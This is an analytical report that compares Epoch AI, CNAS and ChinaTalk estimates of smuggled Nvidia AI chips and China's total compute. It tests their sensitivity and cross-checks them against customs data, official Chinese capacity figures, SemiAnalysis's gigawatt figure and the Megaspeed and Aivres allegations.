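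### Three models of the same smuggling

Epoch AI's report compares its results with those of the two earlier models. Grunewald and Fist covered 2024, and Zakaria simulated 2025. The ranges are 90% intervals.

| | Earlier model | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | Grunewald and Fist: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
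| Chips, both years | The two combined: 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
| H100e, 2024 | Grunewald and Fist: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100e, both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's median estimates of the number of smuggled chips are 24% higher than the CNAS model's for 2024 and 30% higher for 2025. Measured in H100 equivalents, they are 54% higher in both years, because Epoch AI also assumes a more powerful mix of chips. For 2024, it assumes about 83% of the smuggled chips were of the H100's generation, compared with 67% in the CNAS model.

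For 2025, the difference is in the number of Blackwells. If all the chips were either H100s or B200s, ChinaTalk's average of 1.44 H100e per chip would imply that 30% were B200s, and Epoch AI's 1.71 would imply 48%. Epoch AI bases its higher share on several reports. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after and widely available model, and Epoch AI assumes that B200s were about half of the chips in the Supermicro case and most of those missing at Megaspeed.

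With ChinaTalk's mix of chips, Epoch AI's 280,000 chips would equal about 404,000 H100e instead of 480,000. That 76,000 difference is slightly more than the 72,000 that the Supermicro news added to Zakaria's median. A report on which chips people are smuggling can therefore move the estimate as much as a report on how many.

The widths of the ranges are harder to justify. The top of the CNAS range for 2024 is 45 times the bottom, in chips, while the top of ChinaTalk's range for 2025 is only about three times the bottom. The evidence for 2025 was not that much better, since fewer press reports counted sellers that year. With a range as narrow as ChinaTalk's, one new report should also have little effect on the median, yet one indictment moved it by 30%. The top of Epoch AI's range for 2025 is about seven times the bottom, which seems to reflect the evidence better.

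The three models also share inputs. Zakaria used the CNAS work as a starting point for both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's resale estimate reuses the CNAS ranges, so a mistake in those ranges affects all three studies.

If true sales per seller were half of what the CNAS range implies, which is quite possible because so few sellers have disclosed their volumes, the CNAS median would fall by nearly half. ChinaTalk's total for the two years would fall from 452,000 to about 382,000 H100e, before any correction to its 2025 simulation. Epoch AI's resale estimate would fall from 700,000 to 350,000. Epoch AI also uses a diversion estimate, and giving that estimate a weight of 60% roughly reproduces its published total. With that weight, the combined median would fall from 660,000 to about 500,000.

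### How to report the sensitivity

The simplest check is to change one input at a time and hold the others at their central values. Doing this with the hand calculation for Epoch AI's diversion estimate, which starts at about 610,000 H100e, gives the following totals.

| Input | Settings | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the Supermicro purchases that reached China | half / all | 500,000 / 730,000 |
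| Share of Megaspeed's missing chips that reached China | none / all | 440,000 / 790,000 |
| Accuracy of reporting | 61% / 94% | 470,000 / 720,000 |
| Detection rate | 80% / 10% | 190,000 / 1.5 million |

Within the ranges Epoch AI chose, Megaspeed affects the total more than Supermicro does. But those ranges don't capture all of the risk. Removing Supermicro altogether cuts the total by more than half, while removing all ten smaller cases only lowers it to about 520,000. If an analyst publishes the total with each major case removed in turn, readers can see in advance how much an acquittal or a corrected chip count would matter.

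Changing one input at a time can miss combined effects. The Supermicro indictment is evidence about the known amount, the detection rate and the chip mix, so a full account of its effect would change all three together. That takes more work, and the analyst has to decide how a new case should change the detection rate, a question they can avoid by keeping the rate fixed.

Publishing the previous median is easy and lets readers see how far a new report moved the estimate. ChinaTalk did this, and without the earlier median of 240,000, outsiders could not have measured the effect of the indictment. Publishing the old range also helps, because a large revision can still fall within it. Grunewald and Fist revised their 2023 forecast elevenfold, but the new median was still within the range given in CNAS (2023), which ran from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year.

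CNAS and ChinaTalk both link to their code, which lets readers test changes the analyst didn't think of. To trace a revision, readers need both the old and new versions, with a note of which inputs changed and which report prompted each change. They also need the date of the latest evidence in the model. ChinaTalk's estimate dates from April 2026, but Epoch AI's comparison lists it as April 2025, almost a year before the indictment that raised it. A reader who trusted the wrong date would conclude that Zakaria had reached 312,000 without knowing about the Supermicro case.

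## Does agreement between two methods make the figure more reliable?

How much agreement between two methods supports a figure depends on how likely they would be to agree if one or both were wrong. ChinaTalk's two estimates of China's compute both came to about 2.8 million H100e. Aqib Zakaria counted chips, and Nick Corvino estimated how much work the chips have to do. Zakaria wrote that the convergence "suggests we may be on the right track".

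### From workloads to chips

Corvino began with inference, estimating that serving all of China's AI workloads, from chatbots to recommendation algorithms, would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. The largest share, about 50,000 H100e, would serve companies that connect their own software to AI models. To estimate that share, he started from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year (a token is a word or part of one) and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. Those minimums add up to 290 trillion tokens a year, which would occupy about 41,000 H100e at 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour. He then added rough figures for other American providers and assumed that Chinese demand was 40% of the American total.

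Other items rest on less evidence. Corvino estimated 30,000 H100e for recommendation systems and 45,000 for a miscellaneous group that includes surveillance and military uses, the figure he is least confident in. He also estimated that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100e. At the processing rate he used for companies, the same users would need nearly 16,000.

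Corvino assumed that 55% of inference chips are busy at a given moment, since demand falls at night and operators keep a reserve for peaks. For training, he took the 2.788 million H800-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, raised the figure by half to allow for underreporting, and scaled it up to cover all Chinese developers. That gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips run for four months a year at 80% of capacity, each supplies 2,336 hours, so training would require about 128,000 H100e.

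These steps give the smallest stock that could do the work. To estimate China's total stock, Corvino divided that figure by 20%, his estimate of the share of all the chips China has ever bought that is in operation at a given moment. The rest are in transit, in clusters still starting up, idle between training runs, or in reserve.

- Inference chips: 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000
- Minimum stock: 431,000 + 128,000 ≈ 558,000
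- Total stock: 558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

### One divisor sets the total

The last step divides the estimate by 20%, which multiplies it by five. Corvino bases the 20% on conversations and the range other people commonly propose, and he considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible.

| Assumption | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| Whole-fleet use of 10% | 5.6 million |
| Whole-fleet use of 20% (published) | 2.8 million |
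| Whole-fleet use of 30% | 1.9 million |
| Inference chips busy 40% of the time | 3.6 million |
| Inference chips busy 70% of the time | 2.3 million |

Corvino warns that one percentage point of whole-fleet use changes the total by about 186,000 H100e. That is an average over his range, calculated by dividing the 3.7 million H100e between its two ends by 20 points. Because the total is calculated by dividing by the rate, a point matters more when the rate is low. Going from 10% to 11% lowers the total by about 500,000 H100e, a one-point change near 20% moves it by about 140,000, and going from 29% to 30% lowers it by only 64,000.

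The calculation may also count some idleness twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of chips "doing anything" at a given moment, but the 558,000 chips he divides by it already include inference chips waiting for requests and training chips between runs. On average, 237,000 chips are working on inference and about 34,000 on training (298 million hours spread over a year). Dividing their sum, 271,000, by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published total. The published figure makes sense only if 20% means the share of chips in regular service, whether or not they are busy.

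Two sources give some evidence of idle chips in China. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）* (2025), a report on AI computing centres from a Chinese state research institute, describes wide differences in load between centres and singles out those built by local governments and state-owned investors. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes the same pattern, with chips sitting in scattered, poorly run sites while good capacity is scarce. Both support a low utilisation rate for part of the stock, but neither gives a national average that could replace Corvino's guess.

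### How surprising is the match?

If Corvino's workloads are right and any whole-fleet utilization rate between 10% and 30% is equally likely, the demand-side total has a 92% chance of falling inside Zakaria's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. The two ranges were therefore almost bound to overlap. The total falls within 10% of 2.8 million only if the rate is between about 18% and 22%, which has a one-in-five chance. Corvino wrote that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

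Even if the two methods were independent, the demand-side estimate would narrow the range only a little, because it is so uncertain itself. Zakaria's estimate can be modeled as a lognormal distribution with a median of 2.8 million H100e and the same relative width as his published range, which gives about 1.7 to 4.6 million. If Corvino's workloads could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, in addition to the uncertainty about the 20%, combining the two estimates by Bayes' rule gives a range of about 1.8 to 4.3 million.

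The same calculation can be reversed to estimate the rate from the stock. If the stock is 2.8 million H100e, Corvino's workloads imply a rate of 20%, and if it is 4 million, they imply 14%. Used this way, the demand side estimates how much of the stock is in service and adds no information about its size. The 558,000 H100e figure is a lower bound on the stock, but legal imports and domestic chips alone come to more than twice that.

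The two totals may also cover different chips. Zakaria's includes about 1 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. Corvino divides by the share of chips that China has *purchased*, which should exclude rented ones. The comparable supply-side figure would then be 1.8 million, and the demand-side estimate would be more than 50% above it. Matching them would take a rate of 31%, just above the top of Corvino's range. But some of his workloads surely run on rented chips in Malaysia and elsewhere, so Corvino's total arguably should include them. The two articles leave this open, although more than a third of the total depends on it.

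### A check that came out differently

A reader of the ChinaTalk article tried a separate check, using an official figure for how many tokens China's AI services handle. Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, put it at 140 trillion a day in March 2026, up from 100 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026). At Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100e per hour, handling 140 trillion a day would take 7.3 million H100e running continuously. At the same rate, the computing stock he estimates is used for inference would handle fewer than 5 trillion tokens a day.

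Neither the March figure nor the year-end one is an outlier. *2025年我国数据生产总量占全球超27%* (Liu, 2026) reports a national survey that counted about 21,100 trillion tokens for the whole of 2025, which would have needed 3 million H100e running all year. Using the 7.3 million in the rest of Corvino's calculation would give China about 67 million H100e, more than three times the world's total.

So the processing rate cannot be right for the tokens in the official count. For 237,000 H100e to handle 140 trillion tokens a day, each would have to process about 25 million an hour. That is more plausible if the count includes the text that users submit, which takes far less computing per token than writing a reply, and if small models handle much of the traffic. But then Corvino's token volumes and his processing rate may both be far too low. The two errors would offset each other in the total, so a match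 with the supply-side estimate could not reveal them.

### Two estimates of smuggling, combined

Epoch AI designed its two estimates of smuggled compute to be compared, because a smuggled chip has to be diverted from a legitimate supply chain and then resold in China. The median is 530,000 H100e (180,000 to 1.6 million) for the diversion estimate and 700,000 (230,000 to 2.3 million) for the resale estimate. The medians are close, but the ranges are so wide that the medians could have differed by a factor of almost five and still been statistically consistent.

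Epoch AI combined the two estimates by repeatedly drawing one total from each distribution and taking their weighted average, with more weight on diversion. A high draw from one is often paired with a low draw from the other, so the averages cluster together. The published range, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, is therefore narrower than either original range, and the median of 660,000 is higher than the roughly 600,000 that a weighted average of the two medians would give. Epoch AI attributes both effects to its method.

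The alternative is a mixture, like Grunewald's blend of the two memory figures. Its range stays wide because errors in the estimates don't cancel out. The table compares the approaches, assuming both estimates are lognormal and giving the diversion estimate 60% of the weight in the averages.

| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Average, unrelated errors | 660,000 | 290,000–1.5 million |
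| Average, errors half shared (correlation 0.5) | 630,000 | 240,000–1.7 million |
| Average, errors fully shared | 600,000 | 200,000–1.9 million |
| Mixture with equal weights | 610,000 | 200,000–1.9 million |

The first row almost reproduces the published figures, so Epoch AI seems to have sampled the two sides independently, which is hard to justify. Five of its cases appear in both tables of evidence. They are small, about 9,000 chips in total, but the Financial Times sales may also overlap with the Supermicro case. The resale side's 82% share for intermediaries is based mainly on the known *diversion* cases. Errors in the chip mix probably affect both sides.

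The two largest uncertainties, the detection rate and the volume per seller, are separate inputs, but both depend on how much reporters miss. If smugglers hide their business better than analysts assume, the diversion estimate and the resale estimate will both be too low.

Research on combining forecasts does not settle the matter. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) tested a related method on past studies of expert judgement. The method averages the experts' low ends and, separately, their high ends, as in the third row of the table. A standard test rejected the resulting ranges as inaccurate in 28 studies, but rejected equal-weight mixtures in only 2. Averaging independent draws gives an even narrower range, so it carries a greater risk of making the range too narrow. But mixtures can also be too wide, and *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability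 Distributions* (2023) describes the results from different fields as mixed.

For Epoch AI's two estimates, the mixture is the safer choice because they share evidence, which removes the main reason to expect their errors to cancel. Using the mixture instead of independent averaging changes the median by less than a tenth, but it raises the share of totals below 300,000 H100e from about 6% to about 15%. Epoch AI is "almost certain" that smuggling exceeds that figure.

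### China's official figure

The Chinese government also publishes a total, based on data it collects separately from the American researchers. In January 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry, put it at 1,590 exaflops, in remarks that China Electronics News printed without a number format. The National Data Administration's report on digital development in 2025, released on 8 June 2026, gives the same figure for AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 and specifies FP16, the 16-bit format, as Gao (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*.

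Estimates of computing capacity depend heavily on the number format used. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites only 90 exaflops of AI capacity at the end of 2024, out of a national total of 280 for all kinds of computing. The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives that 280 in FP32, a 32-bit format in which AI chips are much slower. The Digital China Summit (2025) gives 748 exaflops for the first quarter of 2025. Most of this eightfold increase from 90 within three months must come from the change of format. South China Morning Post's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) explains that comparisons with the Top500 list of supercomputers are similarly misleading, because the list uses a more demanding standard than the Chinese figures do.

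An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Blablová and Rahman, so 1,590 exaflops equal about 1.6 million H100s. H100-equivalents (H100e) are normally based on 8-bit speeds, but using 16-bit speeds makes little difference here. For example, the Ascend 910C equals 0.76 of an H100 at 16 bits and 0.77 at 8 bits.

| Date | Official capacity (exaflops) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
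| March 2025 | 748 | 760,000 |
| June 2025 | 788 | 800,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |

The June 2025 figure, which the Henan provincial government's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) also reports, belongs to the same series as the later ones. Xinhua (2026) reports 2,185 exaflops at FP16 for June 2026, up 177% from a year earlier, which implies about 788 exaflops for June 2025. A change of number format therefore does not explain why the total doubled in the second half of 2025.

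New chips probably do not explain all of the increase either. It equals about 810,000 H100e in six months, while Epoch AI's count of Huawei's output and ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling add up to only 840,000 for all of 2025. Smaller Chinese chip designers supplied some of the rest, but officials probably also began to count chips already in the country, either because operators had just installed them or because more operators reported.

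A figure for China's own computing facilities should exclude chips rented abroad but could include smuggled chips, since selling them is legal in China. The official total may also include older and smaller chips that the American researchers leave out. It counts chips at their rated speed, and officials with national capacity targets to meet have a reason to count generously. In December 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025) reported that a new national platform could monitor 857,000 petaflops of computing resources. That is at most 54% of the official total, so much of the rest must come from operators' reports or estimates.

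ChinaTalk's supply-side figures for chips inside China add up to 1.8 million H100e with smuggled chips and 1.4 million without them. The official figure of 1.6 million could be consistent with the higher total if it misses some chips, or with the lower one if it includes some that ChinaTalk omits, so we can't use it to tell how many chips were smuggled. It is evidence against reading Corvino's 2.8 million as chips located in China, because the official total would then have to miss more than two fifths of them.

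### What makes a cross-check informative

Agreement between two methods makes the figure more reliable only if the second method uses data that the first did not. The official capacity figure meets this condition, as far as outsiders can tell, but Epoch AI's two smuggling estimates meet it only partly. Customs records are another separate source, and Epoch AI has since searched them for signs of smuggling through Malaysia.

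The two methods also need separate assumptions. A diversion estimate and a resale estimate that assume the same mix of chips when converting to H100e will both be too high if that mix overstates the share of powerful chips, even when they use different cases. An analyst can test for this by changing one shared assumption at a time and checking whether both totals change.

Finally, a check is useful only if it could contradict the estimate. Electricity use is nearly worthless as a check, even though it rests on separate data. *去年我国已建成四十二个万卡级智算集群* (Wang, 2026) reports that China's computing centres of all kinds used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1.8 million H100e running all year at that power would use about 11 billion. Corvino's highest total, 5.6 million, would use 34 billion, or about 70 billion if servers and cooling doubled the consumption. Both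 totals fit easily within the national figure, as would almost any other estimate.

Corvino's method could give a different total from Zakaria's count if the whole-fleet rate were measured. Officials could measure it by averaging the load on the chips that the national platform already monitors. A measured rate of 40% would lower the demand-side total to 1.4 million H100e, and one of the two ChinaTalk estimates would have to change.

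## Did later evidence fall inside the published ranges?

ChinaTalk and Epoch AI published their estimates of chip smuggling into China in April 2026. By the end of November, researchers and journalists had released several new figures, in dollars, gigawatts, chips and shares of a world total. None is a direct count of all the smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimated that 211,000 to 1.1 million smuggled chips, or 294,000 to 1.6 million H100e, arrived before the end of 2025. To compare that range with a newer figure, an analyst has to convert units and check that both cover the same period and the same kind of chip.

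### Two customs services and one shipment

When a server is shipped from Malaysia to China, Malaysian customs should record an export and Chinese customs an import. Epoch AI compared the two sets of records in September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

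Smuggling could leave such a gap because the sender is evading American controls and may give a false description or destination, while the buyer can file accurate import papers because Chinese law lets them own the chips. Outlook India reports that in October, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.1 million, in a consignment declared as electronic components. Had the consignment gone through, Malaysia would have recorded no server exports from it.

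Legitimate trade can also produce a gap. Importing countries usually include freight and insurance in a shipment's value, and exporting countries usually don't. But adding 10% to Malaysia's $0.6 billion accounts for only $60 million of the difference. Goods that leave in one year and arrive in the next also cause errors, but these are small over two years unless trade jumps just before or just after that period.

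Sales through a third place are harder to rule out. An importing country usually records where goods were made, while an exporting country records where it believes they are going. If a company assembles a server in Malaysia and sells it to China through a distributor in Singapore, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. An analyst can test this by checking whether Malaysia's recorded server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong are large enough to include the missing $3.2 billion.

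The two services may also classify the same goods differently. According to TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, Nvidia's AI servers usually fall under one customs heading and its standalone accelerators under another. The firm also notes that the codes alone cannot distinguish AI servers from basic laptops. If one country records a shipment as components and the other records it as computers, the gap in server trade would widen even if both declared the destination correctly.

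If the whole $3.2 billion was smuggled chips, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e at the rate used earlier for the Supermicro case, 56,000 H100e per billion dollars. If Chinese importers declared the resale price, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, the total would be between 90,000 and 120,000. Both results are well below the bottom of the April range, as one would expect for a single route, so the trade data fit almost any total in that range. The data are useful mainly because they don't depend on a journalist or prosecutor having found a smuggler.

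Malaysia's own imports give a rough check. *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, an article by Fernholz for the technology site TechCrunch, cites Epoch AI data that put those imports at 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 and 2025. At $25,000 each, the missing $3.2 billion would buy 128,000 chips, equal to almost half of those imports. That share is high, since Malaysia was also filling large data centres in Johor, but it isn't impossible. At about $42,000 each, the resale price Gate of the Era charged, the money would buy 76,000 chips.

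### Where the world's chips ended up

In October 2026 Epoch AI extended the use of customs data to the whole world with its AI Chip Imports explorer, which combines countries' customs records with estimates of domestic production to work out where chips went. Epoch AI found that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The explorer counts chips by location, so a cluster that ByteDance rents in Johor is included in Malaysia's total.

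Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, reports some of the explorer's yearly figures second-hand. The United States received about 60% to 63% of each year's new compute from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026. These figures make Epoch AI's older list of data centres look less reliable as a guide to national shares. In March 2025 the list had 75% of its capacity in the United States, roughly ten points more than is consistent with the yearly figures.

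China's share of about 10% agrees with the April estimates. ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China came to 9% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and replacing its smuggling figure with Epoch AI's median raises that to 10%. But this is a weak test of the smuggling range, because one percentage point of the world total is 200,000 H100e, nearly a third of Epoch AI's median. With 1.4 million H100e of legal imports and domestic chips, a 9% share would imply about 430,000 smuggled H100e, and an 11% share about 830,000. The explorer also covers six more months than the April estimates, to June 2026, and customs records include a smuggled chip only if the importer declared it recognisably.

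The explorer is more useful for checking a much larger number. According to Fernholz, Epoch AI estimates that about two million advanced chips reached China by disguised routes in 2024 and 2025. This is more than four times the April median of 466,000 chips and almost twice the top of the April range. Epoch AI's own summaries of the trade study and the explorer do not include this figure, and its research list still showed the April range for smuggling in November.

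Two million smuggled chips would also be inconsistent with the explorer's figure for China. In Epoch AI's April estimate, the average smuggled chip equals 1.42 H100e, so two million would be about 2.8 million H100e. With legal imports and domestic chips added, China would have held about 21% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, twice the share shown in the explorer.

The most likely explanation is that the two million includes chips China bought openly. Epoch AI counts about 1.5 million H20s sold to China between 2024 and the ban of April 2025. Adding its median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips gives 1.97 million. This is a guess, but the close match makes it more plausible that the two million counts all Nvidia chips entering China than that Epoch AI raised its smuggling estimate fourfold without announcing it.

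### What 1.5 gigawatts means in chips

In November 2026 SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the Huawei production estimates, wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports that the figure comes from the firm's Accelerator Model, which tracks where chips are made and where they go. The figure excludes the H20 and H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with export rules. The model is proprietary, and SemiAnalysis did not publish the number of chips or how many were from each generation.

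An analyst who wants H100e must therefore choose a chip and decide what the power figure covers:

H100e = total power ÷ power per chip × H100e per chip

An H100 or H200 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 up to 1,000. If 1.5 gigawatts is the rated power of the chips alone, it corresponds to 2.14 million H100s or 1.5 million B200s. If it covers whole data centres, it also includes the servers' other parts, the network and the cooling. The table assumes that these double the power per chip, a round number for illustration. The last row uses a mix of 72% H100s and 28% B200s, which matches Epoch AI's average of 1.42 H100e per chip.

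| Chips assumed | Chip power alone (H100e) | Whole-facility power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| All H100 or H200 | 2.1 million | 1.1 million |
| All B200 | 3.8 million | 1.9 million |
| April mix | 2.7 million | 1.4 million |

The estimates run from 1.1 million to 3.8 million H100e, and the top of Epoch AI's range is 1.6 million. Every mix in the table exceeds 1.6 million when calculated from chip power alone, but only an all-B200 stock does when calculated from facility power. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis probably used the chips' rated power, though the firm does not explain the conversion.

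Epoch AI's figures for the world give a ratio between the two columns. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's 15 million H100e require over 10 gigawatts, or at least 670 watts each. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power at most 2.25 million H100e. The ratio depends on the world's mix of chips, which includes Google's and Amazon's, so it is a rough guide to an all-Nvidia stock.

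The dates may account for part of the difference. The SemiAnalysis figure covers "recent years" and was published eleven months after the end of the period in the April estimates. If smuggling had continued through October 2026 at the 2025 median of 480,000 H100e a year, another 400,000 would have arrived, raising Epoch AI's median from 663,000 to almost 1.1 million, the lowest entry in the table. But smuggling may have slowed in 2026, since Epoch AI expected the exposure of several large operations to reduce it.

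The definition of China may matter too. Fernholz mentions reports that 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The chips alone would draw about 0.42 gigawatts. If the Accelerator Model counts Hong Kong as part of China and treats these H200s as restricted, they would make up more than a quarter of its total, even though nobody smuggled them.

SemiAnalysis also claims that the US Commerce Department reached a similar conclusion about the scale of the trade. The department's estimate would be valuable support if it used separate information, but the firm's account of it is second-hand. For now, the 1.5-gigawatt figure suggests that the true figure lies in the upper half of the April range or above it, but it is unclear which without the conversion.

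### Megaspeed, with a larger number

The most direct challenge to an April input is an allegation about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI had allowed for between zero and 50,000 of the company's chips reaching China. The Information later alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 chips into China, almost five times the top of that range.

The increase is smaller in H100e than in number of chips. Outlook India's account of the allegation lists H100s, H200s and some A100s, which together equal somewhat less than 240,000 H100e. Epoch AI had assumed that 80% of the missing chips were B200s, so its estimate of 50,000 chips equalled 111,000 H100e. The new figure is about twice that.

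The alleged 240,000 chips may also include some that Megaspeed bought but did not divert to China. Outlook India values the shipments at $7.5 billion or more, about $31,000 per chip, so the value and the chip count probably describe the same hardware. But ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* says Megaspeed reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. If the 240,000 are all the chips the company bought, they include the 86,000 that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites, and at most 154,000 went to China. Outlook India adds that the investigation covers both shipping hardware into China and renting capacity in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. A smuggling estimate should not include the rented chips.

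The table repeats the earlier hand calculation, which assumes that reporting is 80% accurate and that a quarter of smuggling is detected. It keeps the Supermicro case at 106,000 H100e and the ten smaller ones at 30,000, and changes only the figure for Megaspeed. The last column shows the detection rate that would keep the total at Epoch AI's published median of about 660,000.

| Megaspeed chips that reached China | H100e | Total at 25% detection | Detection rate for a total of 660,000 |
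|---|---|---|---|
| April midpoint | 56,000 | 610,000 | 23% |
| April maximum | 111,000 | 790,000 | 30% |
| 240,000 less Nvidia's count | 154,000 | 930,000 | 35% |
| All 240,000 | 240,000 | 1.2 million | 46% |

All four totals lie inside the April range, as do all four detection rates. An analyst could accept the whole allegation and either double the estimate or conclude that investigators had found a larger share of the smuggling than previously thought. If the two assumptions are equally uncertain, the compromise described earlier gives about 890,000 H100e and a detection rate of 34%.

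The allegation affects the bottom of the range more clearly. If all 240,000 chips reached China, the known cases would total 376,000 H100e, or about 300,000 after the 20% discount for inaccurate reporting. In that case, the true total could be as low as 294,000, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, only if almost nothing had gone unnoticed. Even with a figure of 154,000 for Megaspeed, the discounted known cases total 232,000, more than the 194,000 at the bottom of ChinaTalk's range.

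But the evidence for the allegation is still thin. Reuters could not verify it, and the Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed only that they are criminally investigating Megaspeed, according to ChinaTalk. The allegation also doesn't separate chips moved in 2026 from those moved earlier. An analyst revising the model in November could reasonably have widened the Megaspeed input to a range of zero to 240,000 H100e. With every value equally likely, the midpoint would be 120,000 and the hand-worked total about 820,000.

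### The same servers in several reports

A second investigation concerns Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur. ETV Bharat's *How Blacklisted Chinese Firm Gained Access To America's Latest AI Chip Tech* (2026) reports the New York Times' finding that Aivres exported $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, and that the technology went from there to China. More than $3 billion of it was servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At 56,000 H100e per billion dollars, those servers would amount to about 170,000 H100e.

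The Malaysian trade gap (180,000 H100e), the Megaspeed allegation (240,000) and the Aivres servers (170,000) add up to 590,000, not far from the whole April median, but this sum could count some chips more than once. Epoch AI notes that Aivres was reportedly one of Megaspeed's suppliers, and Megaspeed has a Malaysian subsidiary. A server that Aivres sold to Megaspeed and that later went from Malaysia to China could be in all three figures. The different chip models limit the overlap between the Megaspeed and Aivres totals, but measuring it would require serial numbers or shipping records.

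One rack has been traced by its serial number. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (Huang is a former Megaspeed executive) reports that a Shanghai company offered the rack as collateral for a bank loan, and that the filing included the serial number. Bloomberg matched the number to a model built by the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte then checked its records and found that it had legally delivered the rack to a Malaysian buyer in late 2025.

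The rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, or about 180 H100e if each counts as much as a B200, which is too few to noticeably change a national estimate. But the rack confirms that restricted hardware bought in Malaysia reached a Chinese data centre, which the trade gap could only suggest.

### Counts with names and dates attached

The shipments that researchers have documented one by one are far below gigawatt scale. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) covers contracts that Chinese universities and research institutes signed between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. The contracts list at least 56 restricted American chips, worth about $1.7 million, often in large orders for many other products. The 50 shipments that C4ADS found in trade records, about 540 chips by the earlier conversion, went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

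Together these make roughly 600 chips, or 0.3% of the bottom of Epoch AI's range, a count small enough to be consistent with every estimate in the literature. The trade gap, which comes from comparing customs totals and does not depend on documents that name the chips, is about 240 times as large in value as the 50 shipments. The shipments are better evidence than the trade gap that particular chips arrived, but much worse evidence of how many did.

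Individual cases can still inform one input, the share of servers that reach China. Tom's Hardware describes a Taiwanese prosecution over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, of which 74 (57%) reached China. Epoch AI assumed that between half and all of the servers in the Supermicro case arrived. The Taiwanese share is near the bottom of that range. It supports the range but doesn't justify narrowing it, because it comes from one much smaller operation.

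### Nvidia's position and the officials'

Nvidia's public position was incompatible with all of these ranges. Jensen Huang maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Quartz, and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary, contradicted him before Congress, saying that diversion was "happening" and calling it "a fact".

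The rack in Shanghai weakens Huang's argument about weight, since The Straits Times puts the weight of a similar rack at more than 1,500 kilograms. Fernholz reports that Nvidia also vouched for Megaspeed's data centres on the basis of site visits. Nvidia knows more than anyone about its first sale of each chip, but its knowledge of later sales depends on what customers show its inspectors, and it has a commercial interest in denying that chips are diverted.

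Nvidia also made a more limited argument, which the new evidence doesn't refute. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) reports Nvidia's response to plans for data centres in Xinjiang that would use restricted chips. Nvidia pointed out that it doesn't service or repair such chips and said that data centres built on them were inefficient and not cost-effective. If this is right, China gets less use out of smuggled chips than their H100e rating implies, but the number of chips is the same.

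American officials' estimates have risen. In July 2025 they estimated that China had about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to RCR Wireless, and people familiar with the investigations doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000. By November 2026, The Straits Times reported, officials believed that the trade was worth billions of dollars. At $25,000 per chip, $2 billion would buy 80,000 chips, more than three times the earlier estimate.

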